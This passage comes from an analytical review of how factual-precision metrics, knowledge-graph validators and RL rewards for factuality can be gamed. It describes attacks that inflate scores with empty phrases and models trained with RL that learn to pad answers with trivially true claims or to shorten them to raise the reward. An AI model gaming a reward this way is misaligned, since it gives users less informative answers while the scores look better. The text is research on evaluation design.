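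Newer metrics may be less vulnerable. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the test with unrelated source sentences on summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. Scores from a newer, seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck changed very little in all three domains, while other metrics varied. The study did not test the empty phrases, and it started from summaries in general rather than ones with known errors.

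### From attacks to ordinary outputs

A successful attack proves that a score can rise while the text gets no better, and it shows how little effort this takes. Handwritten examples for five people were enough in one case, and a three-word fragment was enough in the other. An attack can't show how often ordinary systems benefit in the same way, because the researchers chose what the bad text would look like. The tuned biography models learned from examples of a style, not from the score, so their results don't establish that a model trained on the score would write this way.

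The little evidence on ordinary text suggests a milder problem. Jiang and colleagues had one annotator rate 40 normal Mistral outputs for repetitiveness and triviality. The averages were 2.83 for repetitiveness, where 3 means that a few facts recur in different forms, and 1.60 for triviality. The annotator rated outputs from which CORE removed many claims as slightly more trivial than those from which it removed few (1.70 against 1.50). With 20 texts in each group and a single annotator, that difference is too small to be strong evidence.

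Obvious claims also enter ordinary evaluations through the splitter. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge claims extracted from 25 normal model responses, without telling them which method had produced the claims. FActScore's splitting covered the content well but scored near zero for uniqueness, and it added many claims as obvious as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". Such a claim counts as correct even if the response gives the wrong date. Overlapping claims can raise or lower the score, since a splitter may repeat an error as easily as a fact. Jiang and colleagues report that filtering changed the factual precision of one ordinary Mistral answer, about North Sentinel Island, by more than 80%. The 80 claims extracted from that answer included "The Sentinelese are a people" and the fragment "Despite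 the risks".

The empty phrase "the document discusses" came from real summaries that scored well. A system that habitually introduces its summaries this way might therefore gain a few points over one that doesn't, without anyone intending it. Ramprasad and Wallace did not measure how much of the score difference between ordinary systems comes from such habits.

Removing content is closer to a mistake that a normal system might make than adding it is. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, collected responses to 6,733 queries and had GPT-4o delete or falsify the most important information in each. Falsifying it lowered FActScore by only about 5 to 7%, and deleting it left the score about the same. One query was about which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The edited response still describes his role as a warrior and spiritual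 figure and his resistance to American and Mexican forces, but no longer mentions the Apache.

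## Knowledge graphs: when scores for single triples and tests of the whole graph disagree

Averaging the scores of a knowledge graph's triples, like checking a text claim by claim, cannot show what is missing. But a graph is easier to test as a whole than a text because people can query it. Researchers can use the graph to answer questions, look for a document's facts in it, or compare it with a reference graph. Several studies report both whole-graph tests and scores for single triples, and the two sometimes rank graphs differently.

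### A diabetes graph with more triples and fewer right answers

*GraphMERT* describes a knowledge graph that gained validity while becoming less useful. The project trained a small language model (80 million parameters) to extract the graph from about 350,000 abstracts of medical papers on diabetes. Training also used a seed graph of 28,533 triples from UMLS, a large collection of medical vocabularies.

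A larger helper model, Qwen3-32B, begins each new triple by picking a head term in an abstract and a relation that could apply to it. The small model predicts the 20 most likely tokens (words or fragments of words) for the tail, and the helper assembles some of them into a medical term. For the head "non-alcoholic fatty liver disease" and the relation cause_of, the tokens included "fibrosis", which became the tail. A final filter removes triples whose meaning is too far from the passage's. Of 1.76 million candidates, 138,201 remained, or 109,293 without repeats.

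Language models then judged the triples in two ways. For the factuality score, which adapts FActScore, the judge saw each triple with its source passage. It was supposed to accept the triple only if the tail fitted the head and relation, the passage supported it, and it added "new, medically meaningful information" to the graph. For the validity score, which is the share of triples labelled valid, the judge saw a list of triples without passages and labelled each one valid, invalid or maybe.

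To test the whole graph, the researchers had another model, Qwen3-14B, answer 69 multiple-choice questions from ICD-Bench, a medical benchmark, using entries retrieved from the graph. The results are averages over three runs. The table compares the full model with three versions that each lack one component. Qwen3-32B was the judge for both triple scores.

| Version | Triples, with repeats | Factuality | Validity | Questions answered correctly |
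|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 138,201 | 69.8% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| No span masking | 185,768 | 69.1% | 69.3% | 58.0% |
| No dropout on relations | 138,363 | 69.0% | 66.0% | 52.2% |
| No graph attention | 155,311 | 68.3% | 67.5% | 53.1% |

Span masking trains a model to fill in blanks that can each cover several consecutive tokens. Without it, each blank covers one token, so the model gets less practice at predicting tokens that belong together. The version trained without span masking usually produced tails of only one or two tokens. Short tails are easier to complete, which explains why this version produced 34% more triples.

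The researchers conclude that the larger graph is less informative. They say it tends to fill up with trivially correct triples such as (diabetes, is_a, disease), which pass the validity check but crowd out fine detail. This is plausible because the question-answering system retrieves at most ten relationships for each entity it finds, so an obvious triple could take the place of a useful one.

### How well the results support this explanation

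In question answering, the full model got an average of only one more question right per run than the version without span masking. The published percentages correspond to 123 and 120 correct answers out of 207, from three runs of 69 questions each.

The counts below, again calculated from the percentages, don't show the larger graph doing worse mainly on the harder questions, which is the pattern one would expect if it lacked fine detail.

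| Difficulty | Answers over three runs | Correct, full model | Correct, no span masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Very easy | 78 | 62 | 60 |
| Easy | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| Medium | 18 | 9 | 11 |
| Hard | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Very hard | 21 | 0 | 2 |

The full model gained seven answers on the easy and very easy questions and lost four on the medium and very hard ones. With so few questions, this pattern is no more reliable than the overall gap.

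Other small changes to the pipeline changed the result much more. Raising the similarity threshold of the final filter from 0.67 to 0.69 lowered accuracy from 59.4% to 52.2%. Accuracy was higher after removing half of the seed graph (56.5%) than after removing a quarter of it (54.6%), which suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise. The researchers also chose their thresholds by trying 16 combinations with the full model on these same questions, which may have given the full model a slight advantage.

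The half-point gain in validity is just as fragile, since replacing Qwen3-32B with Gemini as the judge raises the full graph's validity from 68.7% to 81.3%. Qwen3-32B also accepted only 53.4% of the seed triples from UMLS, a smaller share than it accepted of the machine-extracted ones. Small differences in this score are therefore doubtful evidence of how well a graph follows the medical vocabulary. Without span masking, factuality fell by 0.7 points when the judge relied on the passage alone, and was the same for both graphs when the judge could also accept general truths.

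The researchers also don't count how many triples in each graph are trivial, although their instructions to the helper model already described terms such as "disease" and "complication" as too vague. They say that a version with a simpler training objective leans on trivial words, but the raw predictions they publish from that version and the full model give this claim mixed support. In the predictions for what atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease causes, the simpler version's 20 tokens included "stroke", "infarction" and "angina", while the full model's list included "with", "due" and "of".

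The answering model may also draw on its own medical knowledge. Its prompt forbids this and allows it to say that the graph lacks the answer, but also asks it to choose one of four letters. On 75 questions from another medical benchmark, MedQA, the model answered 85.3% correctly using a graph extracted by Qwen3-32B, even though the judge had accepted only 43.0% of that graph's triples as valid. The comparison includes no run without a graph, so it can't show how many questions the model could answer unaided. The researchers acknowledge that their test may mix the model's knowledge with the graph's.

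So the explanation is reasonable, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The version without dropout illustrates somewhat better what triple scores can miss. Dropout randomly switches off part of a model during training so that the model relies less on memorized patterns. Without it, the model overfitted to the vocabulary of the seed graph and produced less varied tails. The resulting graph was almost exactly the same size as the full version's and its factuality was only 0.8 points lower, but it led to 15 fewer correct answers out of 207. A judge that scores triples one at a time is unlikely to notice a loss of variety, because variety is a property of the whole set.

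### Generic tails and vague relations

For comparison, the researchers had general-purpose language models, including Qwen3-14B and the larger Qwen3-32B, extract diabetes graphs directly from the abstracts. With Qwen3-32B as judge and the passage as the only evidence, the smaller model's graph scored higher on factuality (46.4% to 40.2%) but much lower on validity (31.8% to 43.0%). Gemini's verdicts showed the same reversal.

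According to *GraphMERT*, the smaller model often produced short, generic tails such as "disease" or "complication". The judge could accept these as compatible with the passage, with little weight on whether they fit the head and relation. The larger model produced longer, more specific tails, which the factuality check penalized more. The researchers based this explanation on their own reading of the triples, and they didn't test the smaller model's graph on questions. Still, the differences are far larger than the half point of validity in the span-masking comparison.

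The example also shows that vague triples don't always raise validity. A triple such as (diabetes, is_a, disease) is vague but well formed, while one that attaches a generic tail to the wrong relation is also malformed. Which score rises depends on which flaws the judge misses.

This happened even though the factuality prompt asked for new, medically meaningful information. One likely reason is that the judge was given a triple and a passage but not the rest of the graph, so it could not check what was new. Another is that a judge may recognize a triple as trivial and accept it anyway. In a small check of the full model's graph, GPT-5 used the validity prompt to assess 28 triples about the glucocorticoid receptor, a protein that responds to stress hormones. It accepted 15, including one it described as "Tautologically true", one it described as "Broad but true", and three it noted were duplicates.

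GPT-5 accepted only 4 of the 24 triples on the same topic from Qwen3-32B's graph, but all four were fairly specific. One, for example, linked reduced receptor function to hypertension. If the five tautological, broad or duplicate triples no longer count as accepted, the full model's graph still has more accepted facts, ten to four, but its acceptance rate falls from 54% to 36%, while Qwen3-32B's stays at 17%. The topic is narrow and the samples are tiny, but they show that the full model produces trivial triples too, not just the version without span masking.

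A vague relation can also make a triple less likely to be false. If obesity causes diabetes, it is also associated with diabetes, so (obesity, associated_with, diabetes) is at least as likely to be true as the causal version. In the seed graph, associated_with appears in only 254 triples, fewer than 1%. In the extracted graph it is the most common relation, although the researchers had told the helper model not to overuse it.

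### Two graphs with the same share of correct triples

An item-level score doesn't measure how the triples fit together. In an invented example, a program extracts two graphs from a leaflet about metformin, a diabetes drug. Each graph has six triples, and both contain the same error.

| Graph A | Graph B | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| (metformin, is_a, drug) | (metformin, treats, type 2 diabetes) | Yes |
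| (metformin, is_a, medicine) | (metformin, reduces, glucose production in the liver) | Yes |
| (diabetes, is_a, disease) | (metformin, can_cause, lactic acidosis) | Yes |
| (type 2 diabetes, is_a, disease) | (metformin, can_cause, vitamin B12 deficiency) | Yes |
| (vitamin B12, is_a, vitamin) | (vitamin B12 deficiency, can_cause, nerve damage) | Yes |
| (metformin, is_a, hormone) | (metformin, is_a, hormone) | No |

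Both graphs score 83%. If the leaflet's main points are the five correct facts in Graph B, Graph B covers all of them and Graph A covers none. Graph A is also redundant, since "drug" and "medicine" mean the same thing here, and it has three separate pieces, with no path between metformin and diabetes. In Graph B, a program can follow the links from metformin through vitamin B12 deficiency to nerve damage, a connection that no single triple states.

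The value of a triple therefore depends on the other triples in the graph. Removing (metformin, can_cause, vitamin B12 deficiency) from Graph B lowers its score to 80% and breaks the path to nerve damage. Removing (diabetes, is_a, disease) from Graph A lowers its score by the same amount but loses almost no information. Adding three more synonyms for "drug" to the original Graph A would raise its score to 89%, above Graph B's.

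Real graphs can contain the same fact twice even without synonyms. The diabetes project's list of relations includes both is_a and its inverse, so one fact can produce two valid triples. *TRIAGE* describes the same problem in FB15k, an early benchmark for predicting missing links. Many of FB15k's relations came in pairs, such as "directed by" and "director of", so a model could get high scores by learning to reverse triples it had already seen. A later version of the benchmark removed these pairs.

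Obvious triples can still be useful in a graph. A person knows that type 2 diabetes is a disease, but a program that looks up which diseases metformin treats may need a triple for that fact. About half of the UMLS seed triples state that one term is a kind of another. A graph could be hard to query without such triples, but they would not be enough to make it a good guide to diabetes. This is another reason to judge the whole set, since (type 2 diabetes, is_a, disease) would be a useful addition to Graph B but adds little to Graph A.

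### What triple validators can detect

Better validators would reduce the number of wrong triples, but they would not measure these properties. *KGValidator* (Boylan, Mangla and colleagues, 2024) describes an LLM judge that can use its own knowledge, user-supplied documents, Wikidata or a web search. It labels each triple true, false or "not enough information", and gives a reason. The output has no field for whether the triple was obvious or already in the graph.

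The third answer is useful because reference graphs are incomplete. Many evaluations make a closed-world assumption, counting any triple missing from the reference as false. Boylan and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly names books by James Joyce but loses marks because the test data doesn't list those books.

Some validators are trained for the task, and their training data shapes what they learn to reject. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs be Good Graph Judge for Knowledge Graph Construction?*, fine-tuned the open model LLaMA-2-7B on triples paired with their source documents. They took correct triples from reference graphs and created incorrect ones by replacing the tail of a correct triple with another random entity from the same graph. The resulting model, GraphJudge, classified over 90% of triples correctly on two datasets, in a test whose errors were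 created the same way.

Random replacement usually produces false triples, often obviously false ones. The training data has no category for triples that are true but add nothing. If (diabetes, is_a, disease) is in a reference graph, the model learns to accept it.

Das, Atmakuri and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Knowledge Graph Construction and Evaluation with Multi-LLMs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine several signals. They extracted graphs from 40 cancer reports and gave each triple t a trust score:

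T(t) = λ₁R(t) + λ₂C(t) + λ₃J(t)

R measures how well evidence supports the triple, C is the share of different prompts that produce it, and J is a plausibility rating from GPT-4o. The weights λ add up to 1. C probably favours obvious facts over rare but important ones, because an obvious fact is likely to turn up whatever the prompt.

Das and colleagues assess clinical usefulness, redundancy, gaps and a triple's position in the graph separately from the trust score. For example, they flag "confirms" and "verifies" as duplicate relations. These checks address the right problems, but they help only if someone uses them when deciding which triples to keep. Keeping only the triples with the highest trust scores would raise the average score but could still leave large gaps in the graph.

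### Looking for an article's facts in the graph

A direct way to find gaps in a graph is to check it against a list of facts. *KGGen* (Mo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called MINE that does this. It uses 100 articles of about 1,000 words each, written by a language model on topics from history to psychology. A language model listed 15 facts from each article, and the researchers checked that the facts were accurate and appeared in the text.

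Each system then turns the articles into graphs. For each fact, a search program finds the nodes whose names are closest in meaning to it and collects everything within two links of those nodes. A language model receives only this part of the graph and checks whether it contains the fact. The score is the percentage of the 15 facts that the model finds.

KGGen, the researchers' own extraction system, averaged 66%. The extraction step of GraphRAG, a Microsoft system for answering questions with graphs, averaged 48%, and OpenIE, an older program that analyses sentence structure, averaged 30%. The test measures something that triple accuracy does not, and Graph A would do very badly on it if the 15 facts were substantial.

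That condition matters because the prompt asks for "basic, single pieces of information" and all 15 count equally. If some of the facts are obvious, a graph will earn credit for obvious triples. MINE also has no direct penalty for extra or false triples, so a graph could contain hundreds of errors and keep its score as long as the search still found the right facts. A program could even store each sentence of the article as one long relation and would probably score very well, although the result would hardly be a knowledge graph.

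The judge can also be lenient. One of the facts is that decentralization gives cryptocurrency users more control over their funds. KGGen's graph passed with separate triples for cryptocurrencies being decentralized and for their providing control over funds. The causal link between the two is missing, but a language model can easily supply it, as can a reader who already knows the argument.

The same study shows why counting links is a poor substitute for testing coverage. In OpenIE's graphs, nodes such as "it" and "are" were often among the best connected, although they carry no useful information. Linking every isolated node to a general term such as "disease" would also improve most measures of connectivity without making the graph more informative.

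### Comparing a graph with a reference

An evaluator with a reference graph can measure accuracy and coverage together. Huang and colleagues measured both for GraphJudge, which they use to filter triples extracted by another model, and for six other methods. Accuracy measures how closely the extracted triples match the reference, and recall measures how well the extracted graph covers the reference triples. Both allow for differences in wording.

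On three of the four datasets, the method with the highest accuracy had the lowest recall. The table compares it with GraphJudge, which had the best combined score on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Most accurate method | Its accuracy | Its recall | GraphJudge accuracy | GraphJudge recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenWiki | iText2KG | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| SciERC | KGGen | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
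| Re-DocRED | KGGen | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

This is much stronger evidence of a conflict between triple accuracy and coverage than the one-question gap in the diabetes study. On Re-DocRED, KGGen's accuracy was 6 points higher than GraphJudge's, but its recall was 37 points lower. KGGen's triples left out much of what the reference contained, but these results don't show whether the triples were trivial.

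KGGen had by far the best coverage on MINE, which its own developers designed, and the worst on two of these datasets. The two evaluations used different texts and different versions of GPT-4o, and a reference graph may contain details that MINE's list of 15 basic facts does not. A coverage score therefore means little unless we know what the graph should cover. Huang and colleagues warn that the quality of the reference graphs is questionable. The closed-world problem also applies, because a correct triple that is missing from the reference graph reduces accuracy.

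Matching triples one by one still ignores how they are arranged. In *End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models*, Lo, Li and colleagues (2024) developed measures that account for this arrangement. They use "ontology" in a simplified sense to mean a hierarchy of concepts, such as Wikipedia's categories. They trained a model called OLLM to rebuild such hierarchies from documents and compared its output with the originals.

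Their graph F1 represents each concept's name as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then blends in the numbers of nearby concepts. Two concepts are similar if both their names and their surroundings are similar. A program pairs the concepts in the two graphs to make the total similarity, s, as high as possible, using each concept at most once. If the reference has V concepts and the generated graph has V′, precision is s/V′ and recall is s/V, which gives

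Graph F1 = 2s/(V + V′)

This has the same form as F1@K for a text within its budget, with the size of the reference in place of K. But here s depends on what the graph contains, so a long list of unrelated truths would earn little credit. Using each concept only once also limits the credit for duplicates. Fuzzy F1, a looser measure that Lo and colleagues tested, lacks this restriction, so a graph that lists the same subcategory twice under slightly different names can still get a perfect score.

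Motif distance ignores names completely. It takes every group of three concepts, records how they are linked, and compares how common each pattern is in the two graphs. With pᵢ and qᵢ as the shares of pattern i, the distance is

½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It is 0 if the patterns are equally common in both graphs and 1 if the graphs have no patterns in common.

Lo and colleagues included a baseline that copied the training part of the hierarchy. The table compares its results on Wikipedia categories with those of OLLM and an ordinary language model prompted without examples. Literal F1 counts only links whose wording matches exactly.

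| Method | Literal F1 | Graph F1 | Motif distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the training graph | 0.134 | 0.419 | 0.063 |
| OLLM | 0.093 | 0.644 | 0.080 |
| Prompted model | 0.007 | 0.639 | 0.341 |

Copying the training part beat OLLM on literal F1 and motif distance, because the training and test parts overlapped and had similar shapes. Lo and colleagues conclude that neither measure should be used alone. Graph F1 can also miss differences in structure. The prompted model and OLLM had nearly the same graph F1, although the shape of the prompted model's hierarchy was much further from the original.

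A second test, on the subject classification of a preprint server, shows even more clearly the difference between matching a graph's shape and matching its content. Copying the training graph again gave a very good motif distance (0.037, the best of any method) but reproduced none of the reference's links exactly. Two older extraction methods, which the researchers had given the correct concept names in advance, came second and third on graph F1 (0.553 and 0.546) even though they put almost every concept under the same parent or parents. A system can therefore do well on motif distance by imitating a typical hierarchy, and fairly well on graph F1 by getting the names right.

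### Using question answering to compare graphs

Question answering tests what many graphs are for, but the answering model often has other sources of information. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) shows how much these sources can hide. Its extraction method, D2A-HKG, scored 83% on MINE, compared with 66% for KGGen using the same language model. The researchers then used graphs from both methods to answer questions from the WikiQA dataset, with and without passages of the original text.

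| What the answering model received | KGGen | D2A-HKG | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph and text passages | 82.23% | 83.88% | 1.65 points |
| Graph only | 60.74% | 70.66% | 9.92 points |

The choice of graph made little difference when the model had the passages, because it could find most answers in the text. The gap between the two graphs was six times as large without the passages. An evaluator who ran only the test with passages might conclude that the graphs were almost equally good.

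Without the passages, the model still has what it learned in training. In a small trial, *TRIAGE* found that a capable model could answer correctly even when the search failed to retrieve the necessary facts from the graph. It therefore proposes scoring the retrieved facts before looking at the answer, and separately measuring redundancy and how much of the source the graph covers.

A simpler control would be to run the model without the graph, since only the improvement over that run can be credited to the graph. Questions about invented or very recent facts would also help, because the model could not have memorized the answers. Even then, the result would depend on which questions the evaluator chose. A graph that contains little beyond the facts needed for 69 questions could get a perfect score, and a graph of easy facts would score well on easy questions.

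## What models learn when factual precision is the training reward

Jiang and colleagues' models learned to write obvious claims from examples. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the score itself. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Only Say What You Know* gives the usual objective:

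maximize the average of r(x, y) − β·KL

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, typically the same model before this training. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model.

Recent factuality studies mostly use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose four biographies of one person have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.7, then makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. (Many versions also divide by the standard deviation.) GRPO uses only the rewards, so it reinforces the first answer whether it scored higher because its facts were better, fewer or more obvious. If all four rewards are equal, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

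### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters, on about 4,000 machine-written factual questions. They used VeriScore to count claims, after cutting the time it needs for one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. With S supported claims out of T, their full reward is

R = S/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·W

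The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the untrained model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero. Answers in the wrong format get a reward of −1.

An early experiment shows why the relevance term is needed. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model answered that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave a long list of correct statements about immigration law instead. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but the reader learned only one thing about Wildes, his profession.

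To see what each term does, Chen and colleagues trained models with different weights on the terms and tested them on six sets of prompts. The win rate is how often GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the original model's, so a rate below 50% means the answers got worse as judged by GPT-4o.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
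| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

When precision was the only reward, the model wrote somewhat fewer claims (40.1 instead of 45.6) and more of them were true, but the answers had a lower win rate when GPT-4o judged them. Adding the detail reward raised precision and the number of supported claims again, but lowered the win rate further. The researchers found that these answers contained more general statements that were correct but less pertinent to the question.

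This is the best evidence so far that training on precision can lead a model to make true claims that are easy to make, without anyone showing it how. It is not quite evidence of trivially true claims, because a fact about immigration law may be news to the reader and still be a poor answer to a question about Wildes. The study also doesn't count irrelevant or obvious claims, so the conclusion depends on the win rates and the researchers' own reading.

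The ablation seems to conflict with the paper's report that training for factuality alone shortened answers, though that report may describe earlier runs with a different reward. The 1 added to the denominator probably helps prevent very short answers, even if it was added for another reason. An answer consisting of one true claim scores only 1/2, about the same as the original model's average answer (23.5/46.6), while an answer consisting of twenty true claims scores 20/21.

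Adding safe claims also raises the reward when it has no detail term. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, one more supported claim raises the first term by 0.0064 and, with λ at 0.01, the second by only 0.0003, so it is surprising that the second term changed the results so much. Part of the difference between those two rows may be chance, since the study doesn't report repeated training runs.

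The relevance term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose this version, which has no detail reward, as their main model. The last row of the table shows how this fix can fail. With λ and μ both at 0.1, a model can make up for losing the judge's preference by multiplying 1 + S by about 2.7. With λ at 0.01 and μ unchanged, the multiple would have to be about 22,000. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that each term added to a reward gives the model something else to exploit.

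Even the main model's answers contain some of the weakening that the entailment argument predicts. In a published example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model's answer describes the emergency department as one of the busiest in the country, with over 170,000 visits a year. The trained model's answer describes it as one of the busiest in New York City and gives no number. It also includes the claim that the hospital has been adapting to the needs of the city, which is true of most old hospitals. But the trained model's answer is better overall, because it adds the street address and the hospital's origin as an almshouse in 1736, and omits the original's false claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine was a Bellevue psychiatrist.

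Several other groups have since trained models with versions of this reward, and not all of them got the same gains. *Only Say What You Know* used it as a baseline for a rival method. On Llama-3.1-8B, average precision barely changed (62.9% to 63.0%), while recall, measured against a fixed number of supported claims, rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, precision rose by less than half a point and recall fell by 1.6 points. The Llama results are not directly comparable with the original results, because this team first taught the model to reason step by step and used GPT-5 as the checker. But they suggest that the reward may mostly increase the number of claims when precision is already fairly high.

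### Rewarding coverage of a checklist

The detail term gives a central fact the same credit as a peripheral one. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a rubric for each question. Two language models independently list the points a good answer should cover, and a third merges the lists into a rubric of at most 25 points, each either required or optional.

If an answer covers r of R required points and o of O optional ones, its coverage is

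C = 0.8·r/R if any required point is missing

C = 0.8 + 0.2·o/O if none is missing

If there are no optional points, full coverage of the required ones gives 0.8. Suppose a rubric for a biography of Mary I has five required points and four optional ones. An answer that covers all the optional points but misses one required point, how she became queen, gets 0.64, the same as if it had covered none of the optional points.

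Wang and colleagues measure truth with a stricter score than precision. Grounding, G, is 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentences in the answer, and 0 if it finds any. The judge checks the answer against a source document if the prompt contains one and against general knowledge otherwise. They trained two models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 4,000 prompts, half of which included documents. The table gives average results on four sets of factual questions. W is again a judge's preference for the trained model's answer over the original model's, and S is the number of supported sentences.

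| Reward | Qwen: grounding | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: claims | DeepSeek: grounding | DeepSeek: coverage | DeepSeek: claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| G | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| G + 0.1·log(1 + S) + 0.1·W | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 |
| 0.5·G + 0.5·C | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 |
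| 0.5·G + 0.4·C + 0.1·W | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 |
| C | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 |

(The study's detailed results give the second and third rows for DeepSeek the other way round. Both rewards reduce coverage sharply in either case.)

Training on grounding alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers, but the answers made fewer claims and covered less of what the questions asked for. Training on coverage alone increased coverage and more than doubled the number of claims, but fewer than one answer in ten was free of unsupported sentences.

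DeepSeek provides the clearest case for combining G and C. With equal weights on the two, its grounding was almost as high as with G alone, and its coverage was well over twice as high. For Qwen, the combined rewards improved grounding only slightly.

The average overstates Qwen's loss of coverage. About 70% of the loss comes from one of the four question sets, in which the model writes biographies from memory. The original model's coverage on that set was 0.39, but every trained version scored below 0.05, even the one trained only for coverage. So something other than the grounding reward must be responsible. Without that set, training on grounding lowers coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, while the reward with a detail term and a judge's preference raises it to about 0.55. Generic rewards therefore look better than Wang and colleagues conclude.

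The shortening is clearest on FACTS Grounding, a set of questions about a document in the prompt. After training on grounding alone, Qwen's claims per answer fell from 9.5 to 4.6, and coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43. The model could also have avoided unsupported claims by copying from the document, but it mainly shortened its answers.

Training on grounding or coverage also affected creative writing. On creative-writing prompts, a judge preferred the original Qwen model's text to a fixed competitor's 20.8% of the time. Training on grounding lowered this to 10.8%, and training on coverage raised it to 37.6%. A model that learns to leave things out when trained on grounding may therefore do the same in tasks where there is little to verify.

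### Adding scores or making one depend on the other

Wang and colleagues conclude that a soft sum of grounding and coverage works better than an all-or-nothing gate, which gives no credit for coverage if any sentence is unsupported. They report that gated rubric rewards do badly on other tasks, but their tables only compare rewards that include coverage with rewards that don't, and contain no result for a product such as G × C. Their argument for the sum over the product is therefore based mostly on reasoning.

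Suppose a question has ten required points and an answer covers five, so C is 0.4. The model could add a sixth point, which it would get right with probability q. Let g be the probability that the rest of the answer is fully grounded, and assume the judge counts the sixth point as covered even if the model gets a detail wrong.

| Reward | Expected reward now | With the sixth point | Adding it pays if |
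|---|---|---|---|
| G | g | gq | Never |
| G × C | 0.4g | 0.48gq | q > 0.83 |
| 0.5·G + 0.5·C | 0.5g + 0.2 | 0.5gq + 0.24 | g(1 − q) < 0.08 |

If g is 0.2, close to the original Qwen model's rate, the sum rewards the extra point whenever q is above 0.6. An answer that probably contains an error already has little grounding reward to lose, so adding a fact the model is only moderately sure of can still raise the expected reward. The threshold for q rises as answers become more reliable, reaching 0.91 at g = 0.9.

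The sum also suits GRPO better, because GRPO learns by comparing the scores of answers to the same prompt. On a difficult prompt, perhaps only one answer in twenty is fully grounded. Wang and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt, so about two times in three, all eight would contain an unsupported sentence. Under G × C they would all score zero, and the model would learn nothing from them. Under the sum, the answers with better coverage would still become more likely.

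But the sum still gives models some incentive to write safe but uninformative answers. A single supported sentence that covers none of the points earns 0.5, the same as an answer that covers every point but has one unsupported sentence. Under the product, that single sentence earns 0. In the experiments, a separate penalty for very short answers reduced this incentive.

A sum can also let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this when training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. The first reward, for rubric coverage alone, raised coverage from 22.6% to 35.7% but made the average answer nearly four times as long. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

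Their alternative, called FORK, combines coverage with a form of precision that counts a sentence only if it is both correct and necessary. Each point in the rubric has one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally, and a judge decides how much credit a sentence needs. Five paraphrases of one fact get 0.2 each. The true statement that diabetes is a disease gets no credit and lowers the score unless the rubric asks for it.

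Ryu and colleagues then compared two ways of combining this precision with coverage.

| Reward | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 55.3% | 26.2% |
| Harmonic mean | 53.2% | 32.5% |

With the simple average, the model gave up coverage for slightly higher precision. The harmonic mean gives less reward for that trade. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have a simple average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. Unlike the all-or-nothing gate, the harmonic mean gives partial credit to an answer with a few errors. When the model was trained with the harmonic mean, GPT-5.4 preferred its answers 68.0% of the time, and they were less than half as long as those from the coverage-only reward.

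### When answers get shorter and when they fill up

Answers became shorter in one study and padded in the other partly because of how the two scores are calculated. Adding a safe sentence can raise precision but never grounding, which is all-or-nothing, so the most reliable way to raise grounding is to write less. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a five-sentence answer is fully grounded 77% of the time and a twenty-sentence answer only 36% of the time.

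In early runs with DeepSeek, answers became much shorter within a few training steps. Wang and colleagues responded by adding the penalty for very short answers, so the coverage losses in their table occurred even with that penalty in place.

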